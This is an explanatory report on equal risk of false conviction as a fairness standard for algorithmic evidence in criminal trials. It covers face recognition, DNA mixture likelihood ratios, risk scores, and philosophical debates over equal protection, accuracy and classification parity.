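# Equal risk of false conviction as a fairness standard for algorithmic evidence in criminal trials

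## What the standard requires and what it applies to

Equal risk of false conviction is a fairness standard for the evidence that prosecutors bring to criminal trials. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, and no country can eliminate that risk without giving up prosecution. The standard holds that an innocent defendant should not face a higher risk of false conviction because of race, sex, class or a similar trait, even if the evidence that raises the risk reduces errors overall. Philosophers of law developed the standard for evidence of every kind. It matters for software because prosecutors now routinely use programs both to investigate crimes and to prove guilt, as *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024) describes.

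The standard comes from Di Bello and O'Neil (2020), who argued in *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions* that innocent defendants have a right not to bear a higher risk of false conviction than other innocent defendants on comparably serious charges. They called this right equal protection, and took no position on the clause of the US Constitution with the same name. Only the innocent hold this right, since no court can falsely convict the guilty. But lawmakers cannot tell in advance who is innocent, so in practice they have to extend the same protection to everyone on trial.

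The standard requires equal risk of false conviction among innocent people facing similar charges, so a group's higher risk on one charge is not offset by its lower risk on another. Suppose people in one group are more likely to steal cars, people in another are more likely to steal motorcycles, and courts admit evidence of both tendencies. Neither group is worse off across the two crimes combined, but an innocent member of the first group on trial for car theft still bears more risk than an innocent member of the second group on the same charge. Di Bello and O'Neil count that as a breach of the standard.

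As first stated, the right covers any trait. One of its original proponents later thought this too broad. In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) give the example of a burglar who leaves footprints in a US men's size 10. Innocent defendants who wear that size run a risk that nobody else runs, but this does not seem to treat them unfairly. The later version therefore protects people only against extra risk that comes from belonging to a socially salient group, one defined by a trait that shapes how people treat one another across society, such as race, sex, religion or class. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2023) had already written that innocent individuals should not face higher risks of conviction because they belong to a profiled group. The word "because" is meant causally, hence the name causal equal protection. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi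 acknowledge that which groups belong on the list is partly a matter of policy.

### Matching tools and risk scores

In this report, algorithmic evidence means software output offered at trial to prove guilt. The two relevant kinds of software work quite differently.

Matching tools compare a person with a trace of the crime. *Forensic Technology* (Howard, 2024), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, explains how two of them work. In face recognition, an analyst starts with a photograph of an unknown person, perhaps a frame from a shop camera. The program extracts details of the face, compares them with the images in a database, and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. It can return a list even when the photograph is poor, and the perpetrator may not be on it, since it can include only people whose pictures are in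 the database. An analyst then judges the candidates. DNA mixture software, technically called probabilistic genotyping, can analyze samples that conventional methods can't, such as a smear containing several people's DNA. It compares the sample with a suspect's DNA and calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the sample supports the claim that the suspect contributed to it.

Risk scores estimate how likely a person is to offend, based on what has happened with other people who share the person's characteristics. They do not use traces of any particular crime. The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool from the American company Northpointe that rates people's risk of committing further crimes.

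The difference between the families follows an older distinction among kinds of evidence, based on the direction of cause and effect. Diagnostic evidence is produced by the crime itself, such as a bloodstain, a recording or a witness's memory. Predictive evidence concerns causes or forerunners of crime, such as a motive or a violent upbringing. Profile evidence is predictive evidence of a lasting trait correlated with a type of crime. A violent upbringing is profile evidence because it would count equally against the defendant in any prosecution for violence, while a quarrel with the victim is only predictive because it ties the defendant to one particular crime.

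*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) applies the distinction to software used in policing rather than in trials. It compares a predictive program, which uses historical records to forecast where crime will occur, with a diagnostic one, which scans footage from evenly placed cameras after someone reports a violent crime. Both may send officers to the same neighborhoods. The paper warns against using these labels to decide what is fair, because some prediction is plainly reasonable, such as posting officers at a busy station, and diagnostic evidence can be biased even when it is true. This happens, for example, if witnesses will testify only against Black suspects.

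### The question at trial

The stage at which software is used in a criminal case matters as much as how the software works. A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant is likely to commit an offense of any kind if released. Sentencing and parole also involve predictions about future conduct. A jury deciding guilt must determine whether the defendant committed a specific act at a particular time and place.

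Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, describe these as two hypotheses, one generic and one specific. That someone has committed or will commit some burglary is generic. That the same person committed last Tuesday's burglary is specific, and evidence for the one may do little or nothing for the other. They conjecture that this is part of the reason why people object less to profiling at the bail stage. (Di Bello and O'Neil had assumed that a profile does raise the probability of guilt, and objected to its use anyway.)

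A developer might show that people with high risk scores go on to offend more often than people with low scores. That tests the generic hypothesis, and it may be just what a bail judge needs. But if a prosecutor offered the same score to a jury as proof of guilt, that test would not show how accurate the score is for the question the jury must decide. Risk scores today are mostly used for bail, sentencing and parole, while prosecutors already use DNA mixture software to prove guilt. The standard covers trials that decide guilt, so it applies directly to the DNA software, and to a risk score only if someone proposes using it in such a trial.

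### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

Di Bello and O'Neil define the risk of false conviction as a conditional probability:

P(convicted | innocent)

The bar in P(convicted | innocent) means "given that", so the expression is the probability that the court convicts a defendant, given that the defendant is innocent. The reverse, P(innocent | convicted), is the share of convicted people who are innocent, and it can change even when the first probability does not.

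Suppose a court tries 1,000 people, of whom 100 are innocent, and convicts 5 of the innocent and 810 of the 900 guilty. The risk of false conviction is 5 in 100, or 5%, while the share of convicted people who are innocent is 5 in 815, or about 0.6%. Suppose the police then become careless, so that 500 of the next 1,000 defendants are innocent, but the court convicts innocent and guilty defendants at the same rates as before. It convicts 25 of the innocent and 450 of the guilty. The risk is still 5%, but the share of convicted people who are innocent has risen to 25 in 475, or about 5.3%. An estimate of the share of prisoners who are innocent is therefore not enough to determine the risk an innocent defendant faced at trial.

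The other number that people confuse with the risk is a group's false conviction rate, which is the share of its innocent defendants whom courts convict. This one is harder to distinguish from the risk because it looks like the same quantity measured after the event. The first version of the 2024 paper used two weighted coins to separate a risk that a person bears from a rate that belongs to a group. In an example with made-up numbers, heads means conviction, one coin lands heads one time in ten and the other four times in ten, and each innocent defendant gets one toss of one coin. A defendant's risk is the chance that their coin lands heads, while a group's rate is the share of its members' tosses that actually do.

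Rates can fail to reflect the risks people ran in two ways. The first is chance. If each coin is tossed ten times, both might land heads twice, so the rates match even though the people with the heavier coin ran four times the risk. More tosses would correct this. The second is a difference in how many people hold each coin, which more tosses would not correct. Suppose half of the innocent defendants in one town get the heavier coin, but only a fifth of those in another town do. The long-run rates will be 25% and 16%. Yet a person holding a given coin runs the same risk in either town, and the town may have had nothing to do with who got which coin. A difference in rates is therefore a reason to look for a difference in how people got their coins. Causal equal protection concerns whether group membership made a person's coin heavier.

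Di Bello and O'Neil judge the risk of false conviction from the position of reasonable lawmakers who are designing the trial system. They do this because, once a trial is under way, the outcome may already be settled by who the jurors are and what the witnesses will say, which would make each defendant's actual probability of conviction either zero or one. The lawmakers do not know who the future defendants will be or what will happen in any particular crime, but they know what types of defendant there are, what kinds of evidence may turn up, what prosecutors will probably do with it and how jurors tend to respond. The risk is relative to that information. Lawmakers who deliberately avoid learning relevant facts cannot claim that their ignorance makes them impartial. If published tests show that a face recognition program confuses members of one group more often than others, a reasonable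 designer could hardly ignore those tests.

### What a match does to the probability of guilt

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of the evidence if the defendant is guilty, divided by its probability if the defendant is innocent. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out the rule for using it, known as the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

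posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Prior odds are the odds of guilt before the evidence comes in, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Suppose the rest of the case puts the odds of guilt at 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. The new evidence is a match that would occur 90% of the time if the defendant were guilty and 1% of the time if not, a ratio of 90. Multiplying the prior odds by 90 gives posterior odds of 90 to 10, or 9 to 1, which is a 90% probability of guilt.

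The result depends heavily on the prior odds. If they had been 1 to 1,000, the same match would have left the probability of guilt at about 8%. People often ignore the prior odds. They hear that an innocent person would match only 1% of the time and conclude that the defendant is 99% likely to be guilty. This confuses P(match | innocent) with P(innocent | match), a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

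The likelihood ratio from DNA mixture software usually concerns a narrower claim than guilt. It compares how probable the sample is if the suspect contributed to it with how probable it is if the suspect did not. Someone may have left DNA at the scene innocently the day before. Howard reports that some law enforcement professionals nonetheless read the ratio as the likelihood that the suspect is guilty. The ratio is also hard to check. A laboratory can compare a measured concentration with the true concentration, but a likelihood ratio depends on modeling assumptions and has no true value to compare it with. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* notes that a program might seldom label the wrong person a contributor and still report ratios that are off by a factor of ten. In the example above, a ratio of 9 instead of 90 would lower the probability of guilt from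 90% to about 47%.

### The whole trial as the classifier

In computer science, a classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into categories. Most research on algorithmic fairness treats the software as the classifier, but in the 2024 paper Di Bello and colleagues treat the entire trial as one, a black box that sorts defendants into the convicted and the acquitted. They acknowledge that this is an idealization, which they adopt to sharpen the question. On this view, a face match or a DNA ratio is one input among several, along with the witnesses and the alibi, so the software's error rate is not the same as a defendant's risk of conviction.

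Suppose a tool wrongly matches 1% of innocent defendants in one group and 3% in another, and juries convict 20% of innocent defendants who have a false match against them and 1% of those who do not. The risk of false conviction is then about 1.2% in the first group and 1.6% in the second. The tool's error rate is three times as high in the second group, but the risk of false conviction is only about a third higher. That difference would still breach the standard if it were due to race or class, but nobody could calculate its size from the tool's test results alone. It would shrink if jurors knew about the higher error rate and gave matches in the second group less weight.

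It can also grow, depending on how the defendants got to court. The example assumes that the police already had other reasons to suspect these people when they ran the comparison. If a search of a large database produced the suspect instead, nearly all the innocent defendants will have a false match against them, because that match is what led to their trial. A false match rate of one in a thousand comparisons understates how common false matches are among these defendants, because it is an average over everyone the program compared, and most of those people never become defendants.

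## Why the distribution of risk matters as well as the number of errors

Suppose a country's courts will try 1,000 innocent people on similar charges, 200 from group A and 800 from group B, and lawmakers have to choose between two rules of evidence. Under Rule 1, every innocent defendant has a 3% risk of false conviction. Rule 2 admits a new kind of software output, which changes the risk to 6% for innocent members of A and 2% for innocent members of B. Courts convict guilty defendants equally often under both rules.

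| | Risk in A | Risk in B | Expected false convictions in A | Expected false convictions in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 3% | 3% | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Rule 2 | 6% | 2% | 12 | 16 | 28 |

If only the number of errors matters, lawmakers should choose Rule 2. It leads to two fewer false convictions without letting more guilty people go free. But an innocent member of A runs twice the risk they would have run under Rule 1, and three times the risk of an innocent member of B. This person seems to have a complaint, though it is not obvious what it is. It can't be that courts make too many mistakes under Rule 2, because they make more under Rule 1.

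### The right to due protection

Di Bello and O'Neil start with what innocent defendants can claim without comparing themselves to anyone else. Innocent defendants can't claim a risk of zero, so some risk of false conviction has to be acceptable. Di Bello and O'Neil call a risk excessive if the state could reduce it further without creating an unjustifiable burden, and they call the right not to bear an excessive risk "due protection". The burden may be direct, such as a public defender's salary, or indirect, such as the crimes that guilty people commit after a court acquits them. Lawmakers must weigh these burdens against the harm of false convictions, which Di Bello and O'Neil, like most writers, consider worse than false acquittals.

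Decision theory gives a way to do this weighing for the standard of proof. Hamer (2007), in *The Truth Will Out?*, sets out the usual model. Let p be the probability of guilt given the evidence, L the harm of convicting an innocent person, and R the harm of acquitting a guilty one. The expected harm of convicting is (1 − p) × L, since 1 − p is the probability that the conviction is a mistake. The expected harm of acquitting is p × R. Convicting does less expected harm than acquitting when

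p > L / (L + R)

If a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, a jury should convict when guilt is more than 90% likely.

The harms of false conviction and false acquittal vary from case to case, and the threshold for conviction varies with them. A false conviction for petty theft does less harm than one for murder, so due protection could allow a lower standard of proof for petty theft, provided that false acquittals do about the same harm in both cases. Di Bello and O'Neil see nothing unfair in this. People on trial for petty theft would run a higher risk of false conviction, but the conviction would harm them less.

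The burden of protection also varies between people who face the same charge. A poor defendant who doesn't speak English needs a translator as well as a lawyer. Some groups reoffend more than others, so acquitting their guilty members leads to more crime. Di Bello and O'Neil's main example is education. They write that acquitting guilty people who never went to college leads to more crime than acquitting guilty graduates. If, for illustration, it does twice as much harm, R doubles for defendants without a college education, and their threshold falls from 90% to 9/11, or about 82%. A jury that thought guilt 85% likely would then have to acquit a graduate and convict a non-graduate on equally strong evidence.

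Due protection permits the lower standard for non-graduates but doesn't require it, because the state may always give people more protection than they are due. If lawmakers chose the lower standard, non-graduates could not object that their risk was excessive, because it would not be excessive under the cost-benefit test.

### What the non-graduates can object to

Di Bello and O'Neil think that innocent non-graduates would still have a legitimate complaint. To find the right that explains it, they rule out other candidates.

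The complaint seems just as good when the standard of proof is the same for everyone. Some legal philosophers hold that jurors should convict only if they fully believe in the defendant's guilt, which rules out a varying standard. Di Bello and O'Neil therefore change the example so that the standard stays fixed, but graduates get twelve jurors and non-graduates get six, who are easier to persuade.

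The complaint is about the difference in risk, not the different procedure. Suppose six jurors who must be unanimous are exactly as likely to convict, on any given evidence, as twelve who decide by majority. If lawmakers assigned the two kinds of jury to different people, without any insulting motive, nobody would be worse protected, so nobody would have a grievance.

Another possibility is that the state failed to treat non-graduates as individuals. It ignored, for example, that some of them are elderly and that old people seldom reoffend. To test this, Di Bello and O'Neil imagine that the state enters everything it knows about each defendant into the best available algorithm for predicting reoffending, and assigns six or twelve jurors according to the result. Non-graduates are still more likely than graduates to get six jurors, and Di Bello and O'Neil think these defendants still have a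 complaint. If that is right, making a prediction more individual does not by itself make it a fair basis for distributing risk.

The remaining candidate is a right to equal consideration, which Di Bello and O'Neil find in the work of the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and T. M. Scanlon. The state breaches this right if it distributes risk in a way that nobody could defend without assuming that some people's interests count for less. A state might breach it while giving everyone due protection, if it gave one group more protection than was worth the cost and another group exactly what was worth it. But the state can defend six jurors for non-graduates without assuming that their interests count for less, because it can say that protecting them costs more.

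What is left is equal protection. Unlike due protection, it is comparative, since what it entitles a person to depends on what others get.

The same reasoning applies to Rule 2. Members of A can't easily appeal to due protection. The state could halve their risk by choosing Rule 1, but that would spare six innocent people in A by falsely convicting eight more in B, and a test that counts every false conviction equally would rule this out. They can't appeal to equal consideration either, because the case for Rule 2 gives each false conviction the same weight whoever suffers it, which is why 28 false convictions are better than 30. They can accept all of this and still object that they bear three times the risk of other innocent people on the same charge.

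The argument depends on an intuition about the college case and on ruling out every other explanation of it. It gives someone who sees nothing wrong with the six-person juries no independent reason to change their mind. Others may share the intuition but attribute it to class, because giving smaller juries to the less educated would add to their already many burdens. Di Bello and O'Neil would resist that explanation, because they report the same unease about using a gene variant linked to violence as evidence, although its carriers are not a recognized social group. The example of the burglar's shoe size supports the opposite conclusion, and it later led Di Bello and colleagues to narrow the principle. So even the principle's defenders disagree about traits without social meaning. Both versions of the principle cover race, sex and class, so if A is a group of that kind, its members have a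 complaint under either.

### Measuring the risk before any trial

Di Bello and O'Neil judge risk from the lawmakers' position partly because the right is supposed to guide lawmakers. Lawmakers can know that some non-graduates will be innocent defendants, and that six jurors will convict more of them than twelve would. They can correct that inequality without knowing who is innocent, because jury size is the same for all.

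Other inequalities appear only after the trials, when some innocent people are in prison and others have gone home. This difference is far larger than the one between 6% and 2%, but removing it would require either knowing who is innocent or giving up prosecution.

Another reason is impartiality. Di Bello and O'Neil draw on the philosopher David Wasserman's argument that a lottery can be fair even if the positions of the balls already determine the winner, so long as nobody has any reason beforehand to expect one ticket to win rather than another. The same goes for trials whose outcomes are already settled. Conversely, if lawmakers had good reason to expect more risk for A, they could not defend themselves by pointing out afterwards that the objective chances had happened to be equal.

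A referee of the 2020 paper noticed a consequence of measuring risk this way. If there were only ever one trial, and lawmakers knew who the defendant was, admitting evidence about the defendant's profile would expose this person to no more risk than any other innocent defendant, because there would be no others. Equal protection would then give the defendant no complaint. Di Bello and O'Neil accept this, and say that the defendant would have a complaint as soon as there was a second defendant against whom nobody could use the evidence. This is the correct result for a comparative right. Anyone who thinks the lone defendant is also wronged needs another principle to explain why.

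### Stein's "equal best" principle

Stein (2005) had defended a similar idea fifteen years earlier in *Foundations of Evidence Law*, arguing that the fundamental purpose of evidence law is to apportion the risk of error and rejecting the traditional view that it exists to help courts find the truth. For criminal trials, the book proposed a principle called "equal best". Stein (2015) explains in *The new doctrinalism* that this principle requires courts to give every person the greatest feasible protection against error, and to give all criminal defendants equal protection.

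Equal best thus combines a comparative requirement with a non-comparative one, and the second is stricter than due protection. Hamer, who reviewed the 2005 book, reports that Stein wanted proof of guilt to be next to certain but refused to express this as any probability below 1. He refused because he thought a state with an openly probabilistic standard would have no good answer to an innocent convict who asked, "Why me?" If the threshold is 90%, for example, and courts convict 20 people who are each 95% likely to be guilty, one of them is probably innocent.

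Hamer argues that this standard is unworkable because Stein explains it in two incompatible ways. On one reading, jurors must acquit if they perceive any doubt. Since some doubt is always perceptible, courts would convict almost nobody. On the other reading, only a doubt supported by specific evidence requires acquittal. A defendant with no evidence of innocence could then be convicted even if the prosecution's case was unconvincing, which contradicts the presumption of innocence. Hamer also argues that Stein relaxes the standard when convenient, as with the insanity defense and minor regulatory offenses. Hamer concludes that we must accept some risk of false conviction unless we stop enforcing the law, and that decision theory is the best way to manage that risk.

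Stein tried to derive from his "equal best" standard a strict demand for case-specific evidence, even where none exists. Nance (2007) replies in *Allocating the Risk of Error* that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. The state could protect everyone perfectly from false conviction by prosecuting no one, but Stein clearly doesn't mean "best" in that sense.

These objections concern how much protection people should get. A defender of equal protection can accept them all, because due protection already allows for the drawbacks of protecting people, and the demand for equality is separate. Nance poses more of a threat to equality itself by noting that decision theory gives reasons to let jurors adjust the threshold to each case. Adjusting it to the gravity of the charge does not affect equal protection. But jurors might also adjust it to how dangerous the defendant would be if acquitted.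 Individual juries would then create the same inequality as in the college example, without any lawmaker having decided on it.

Hamer also doubts that rules about admitting evidence exist to allocate risk. A standard of proof settles the verdict, while wrongly admitted evidence may change nothing, or may even contribute to a correct conviction. This seems a fair criticism of Stein's claim about the purpose of evidence law. Equal protection needs only the weaker claim that such rules foreseeably affect risk and that lawmakers are responsible for those effects. Evidence that makes no difference in most trials can still raise a group's risk from 3% to 6%.

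### The case for putting accuracy first

Supporters of Rule 2 have good arguments. In *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006), the epistemologist Larry Laudan judged the rules of criminal trials by how well they help courts get the facts right. *Laudan, Stein, and the Limits of Theorizing About Juridical Proof* (Allen 2010) compares Laudan's view with Stein's and explains why someone might start from accuracy. Rights depend on facts. If someone disputes your ownership of a house, your right to it is worth only as much as the court's ability to work out whether you bought it. Similarly, an innocent person's right to go free is worth little in a court that can't tell who is innocent.

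Because the high standard of proof already shifts errors away from the innocent, Laudan argues, lawmakers should judge rules of evidence by whether they lead to the truth, instead of using them to protect the innocent a second time. Anyone who defends a rule because it reduces false convictions also has to count the false acquittals it causes.

Stein (2008), in *Constitutional Evidence Law*, finds a similar principle in the US Supreme Court's constitutional decisions on trial procedure and burdens of proof. This "least harm principle" requires a rule to work to reduce the net harm from mistaken verdicts. Rule 2 is better than Rule 1 if only net harm counts.

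One can also argue for Rule 2 from the point of view of someone who doesn't know which group they belong to. An innocent defendant picked at random from the 1,000 has a 20% chance of being in A and an 80% chance of being in B. Under Rule 2 this person's risk is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.8%, compared with 3% under Rule 1. So if people had to choose a rule without knowing their group, each would have a selfish reason to choose Rule 2. It is hard to see how a rule that everyone would choose in that position could wrong anybody.

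These arguments are not equally strong. Rights do depend on facts, but that doesn't determine how to share out the errors that remain after courts have done what they can. Pardo (2007), in *The Political Morality of Evidence Law*, argues that evidence law has to do reasonably well at both reducing errors and allocating the risk of them fairly. Pardo doubts that Stein's theory would achieve either, and thinks closer attention to how courts come to know things would help with both. The division of labor doesn't settle the matter either. A high standard of proof shifts errors from the innocent as a group to the guilty as a group, but it doesn't determine how the risk is distributed among the innocent. In the example, the guilty fare the same under both rules, so only the treatment of the innocent is in dispute.

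The argument from ignorance is harder to answer. A defender of equal protection can reply that 2.8% is an average that no actual defendant faces. Members of A know they are in A, and lawmakers know that A exists and can't make themselves impartial by pretending otherwise. But this reply assumes that the state owes a justification to people as they actually are, including their group membership, and someone who thinks fairness means choosing in ignorance won't accept that assumption.

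Rule 1 equalizes the risk but convicts two more innocent people than Rule 2. Di Bello and O'Neil accept that stronger considerations can override equal protection, but they don't say how large a reduction in false convictions would justify unequal risk. Suppose Rule 2 lowered B's risk to 0.1% instead of 2%. Courts would then convict about 13 innocent people under Rule 2, against 30 under Rule 1. Members of A would have the same complaint as before, but it would be much harder to insist that lawmakers act on it.

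Allen accepts neither Laudan's theory nor Stein's. Allen argues that the legal system grew in response to countless pressures and that nobody designed it, so no single aim is likely to explain it. The trial is also only one part of that system. This is a reason for caution about equal protection too, because Di Bello and O'Neil's reasonable lawmaker is a designer. If Allen is right, changing a trial rule to correct an inequality may affect other parts of the system, such as the pleas that defendants agree to, but that doesn't mean lawmakers may ignore an inequality they can foresee.

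Some of the dispute may rest on a shared mistake. Koehler and Shaviro (1990), Redmayne (2002) and Picinali (2016) all suggested that courts should reconsider their resistance to profiling evidence. Like Di Bello and O'Neil, they assumed that such evidence can help to prove guilt. Di Bello and colleagues now dispute this. If the 2026 paper is right, courts that exclude profiling evidence lose no accuracy and face no trade-off. The choice between Rule 1 and Rule 2 would remain for evidence that does bear on guilt, as a face match or a DNA ratio often does. The six-juror example is also unaffected because it involves no profiling evidence.

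### Gains as citizens, chosen traits, and the guilty

A group may benefit from a rule that raises its innocent members' risk of false conviction. Suppose criminals without a college education mostly victimize other people without one. A lower standard of proof for this group would put more of its criminals in prison. Its law-abiding members might then be safer overall, even allowing for the chance of being convicted by mistake, and they might vote for the lower standard.

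Di Bello and O'Neil reply that the state has to justify the risk to defendants, and an innocent defendant is no longer in that voter's position. The higher risk may have been in this person's interest as a citizen, but now that the trial has begun, it is only a greater chance of going to prison. They compare this with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a hundred patients will die unless doctors choose ten by lot and perform fatal experiments on them to save the other ninety. The scheme gives every patient a 90% chance of living before the draw, but afterwards nothing could justify the experiments to the ten who were chosen. Di Bello and O'Neil conclude that a scheme with several stages has to be acceptable to people at each stage, and that the trial is a separate stage.

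Nobody asks defendants to agree to a standard of proof, so their situation differs from that of people who buy insurance. Policyholders who never make a claim have lost money, but they have no complaint because they agreed to the policy. This argument applies only to trials, and Di Bello and O'Neil leave open whether a gain in safety could justify exposing innocent members of a group to a higher risk of mistaken police stops.

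A second objection is that some traits are matters of choice. An editor of the journal that published the 2020 paper suggested that extra risk might be acceptable if people had a fair opportunity to avoid it. Di Bello and O'Neil admit that they have no argument against this, and say only that treating innocent people as equals seems to require ignoring most, and perhaps all, of their choices. Even if everyone had a fair chance to go to college, find a job and get married, they think it would be strange to give the unmarried a worse chance of acquittal. They take the same view of past crimes for which someone has already served the sentence. They concede that the objection is more plausible for people who choose to associate with members of a criminal organization. This is the least developed of their replies, and someone who thinks that people should bear the foreseeable consequences of their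 choices has little reason to accept it.

The argument would extend easily to the guilty, who might have a right to equal treatment among themselves. If an innocent member of A can complain of facing three times the risk of false conviction that an innocent member of B faces, perhaps a burglar from A can complain of being three times as likely to be convicted as a burglar from B. The guilty can't demand the same risk as the innocent, since a court that convicted both equally often would be useless. Di Bello and O'Neil don't rule out a right to equal treatment among the guilty, but they leave it aside because they are less sure that anyone has a right to an equal chance of getting away with a crime.

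### Equality that makes some people worse off

Lawmakers can make unequal risks equal by lowering the higher risk or raising the lower one. If only equality matters, either is acceptable. Critics of egalitarian principles regard this as a serious defect, because it seems perverse to make some people worse off when nobody gains by it. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

Exculpatory profile evidence raises the problem. Suppose every innocent defendant has a 3% risk of false conviction, and a graduate on trial for robbery wants to tell the jury that graduates rarely commit robbery. If the court allows this, the risk for innocent graduates might fall to 2%. The risk for innocent non-graduates might also rise, because jurors may notice that the defense has no such evidence. Similarly, if lawyers always mention that a client has no criminal record, jurors can infer from a lawyer's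 silence that the client has one. But if the judge instructs jurors not to draw this inference and they obey, innocent non-graduates still have a 3% risk, and it is hard to see how anyone has been harmed.

Di Bello and O'Neil say that the non-graduates still have a complaint, because they are just as innocent as the graduates but now run a higher risk of false conviction. Improving other people's position can breach a person's comparative right, just as worsening that person's own position can. Equal protection therefore counts in favor of excluding the evidence, even though doing so would lead to more false convictions and would not lower anyone's risk.

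Di Bello and O'Neil think that where the two rights conflict, due protection should arguably win, and the court should admit the evidence while recognizing that this is unfair to some defendants. Graduates have a right to due protection. Admitting the evidence lowers their risk, and its drawbacks are probably no greater than those of other defense evidence that courts routinely admit. Di Bello and O'Neil also mention a less demanding view, on which equality never requires infringing someone's non-comparative rights, so the two rights would not conflict. They see no such conflict for incriminating profile evidence, since nobody's due protection requires a court to admit it.

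Rule 2 fits neither pattern, because it raises A's risk and lowers B's. Members of B might well say that the protection they are due counts in favor of the rule, since it would cut their risk by a third. The asymmetry between incriminating and exculpatory profiles therefore doesn't settle the case, and lawmakers have to weigh B's gain against both the rise in A's risk and the inequality.

An unequal distribution of risk is easier to justify if everyone's risk falls. Suppose that under Rule 3, which admits a better program, the risk is 2.5% for A and 1% for B. The expected number of false convictions drops from 30 to 13, and members of A are better off than under Rule 1, although their risk is still two and a half times that of members of B. In a footnote, Di Bello and O'Neil suggest that lawmakers might justify this to members of A, as defendants, on the grounds that a higher risk relative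 to others may be acceptable if it is necessary to lower the group's own absolute risk. That condition is not met if the developer could bring A's risk down to 1% as well, say by testing the program on more members of A and correcting its errors, because A's members could then get the benefit without the inequality.

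## Comparing error rates between groups and what the comparison misses

An obvious way to check whether innocent people in two groups run the same risk is to compare how often courts convict them. Let C be 1 if the court convicts and 0 if it acquits. Let Y be 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0 if innocent, and let A be 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other. The two false conviction rates are equal when

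P(C=1 | A=1, Y=0) = P(C=1 | A=0, Y=0)

Equal risk of false conviction is half of a requirement that researchers call classification parity, or equalized odds. The other half is that guilty defendants in both groups must have the same chance of being acquitted.

The test is appealing for two reasons. Its formula looks just like the risk of false conviction with group membership added, and it can be defended from first principles. In *Fair equality of chances*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies treating them differently should have the same expected benefit or harm, whatever their group. Guilt is what justifies punishment. Two innocent defendants are equal in that respect, so they should have the same prospect of acquittal.

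The philosopher Brian Hedden, who rejects parity as a condition of fairness, grants in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that statistical criteria such as parity are attractive because people can check them without seeing inside the algorithm. They need only its predictions and the actual outcomes. In trials, the outcomes are harder to establish. A researcher can find out whether police arrested someone again after a high risk score, but the formula above requires knowing which defendants were innocent, and courts that knew this would not convict them. In practice, researchers have to work from exonerations. To judge the test itself, it helps to suppose that someone does know which defendants were innocent.

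People usually apply the parity test only to groups defined by race, sex, class and the like because, as Di Bello and colleagues point out, some artificially defined group would always fail it.

### Unequal rates where nobody is wronged

In Hedden's objection, everyone in a population gets a random coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, then goes into one of two rooms, also at random. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. Suppose the share of coins that land heads exactly matches the label in each group, so that 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. The algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 3 of the 10 people in room A who get tails, and for 4 of the 10 in room B.

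The error rates differ between the rooms, but it is hard to see what complaint anyone in room B would have. The algorithm used the best available information and ignored which room people were in. Hedden examined eleven statistical criteria of fairness from the research literature, and this example violates ten of them. It satisfies only calibration within groups, which requires that among people with a given score, the share who turn out positive match the score in every group.

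Di Bello and colleagues move the example to a courtroom, with starker numbers. The scores now stand for the probability of guilt, and the court convicts anyone who scores above 0.5.

| | People | Guilty | Innocent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First room, score 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | Convicted |
| First room, score 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | Acquitted |
| Second room, score 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 4 | Convicted |
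| Second room, score 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 6 | Acquitted |

Suppose two rooms each hold ten innocent defendants. The court convicts one of them in the first room and four in the second, so the false conviction rates are 10% and 40%. The court applies the same threshold to everyone, but it makes more mistakes in the second room because the cases there are closer to that threshold.

A threshold of 0.5 is far too low for a criminal trial, and the direction of the disparity depends on the threshold. If the court convicted only above 0.8, it would still convict one innocent person in the first room but nobody in the second. The second room would now look favored, although its occupants and the evidence against them have not changed.

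A fair decision-maker treats borderline cases alike, whichever group they come from, but a group's error rate also depends on how many of its cases are far from the borderline. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) use it to argue against classification parity. They argue that when risk is distributed differently within two groups, the groups' false positive rates will differ too.

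Another philosopher, Robert Long, uses a more familiar setting in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020). A professor grades two sections of a course by the same fallible criteria, and one section wrote more papers that deserve an A. Long stipulates that a B is correct 80% of the time in either section, yet the professor gives a B to 10% of the deserving papers in the stronger section and 40% in the weaker one. This can happen if, for example, each section receives ten Bs, two of which should have been As, and the stronger section has 20 deserving papers while the weaker has five. The error rates are then 2 in 20 and 2 in 5. A complaint from a student in the weaker section would fail, because the professor could reply that the same paper would have received the same grade in the other section.

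Long also holds that students in the two sections face the same risk of error, meaning the same chance that a B is wrong. In a trial, this corresponds to the share of convicted people who are innocent. The risk of false conviction is the chance that an innocent defendant is convicted. It corresponds to the chance that an A paper gets a B, which differs between the sections. The professor's reply is therefore a better answer to a student who wrote an A paper than the equal 20%, which does not address that chance, because the reply shows that the section made no difference to the grade.

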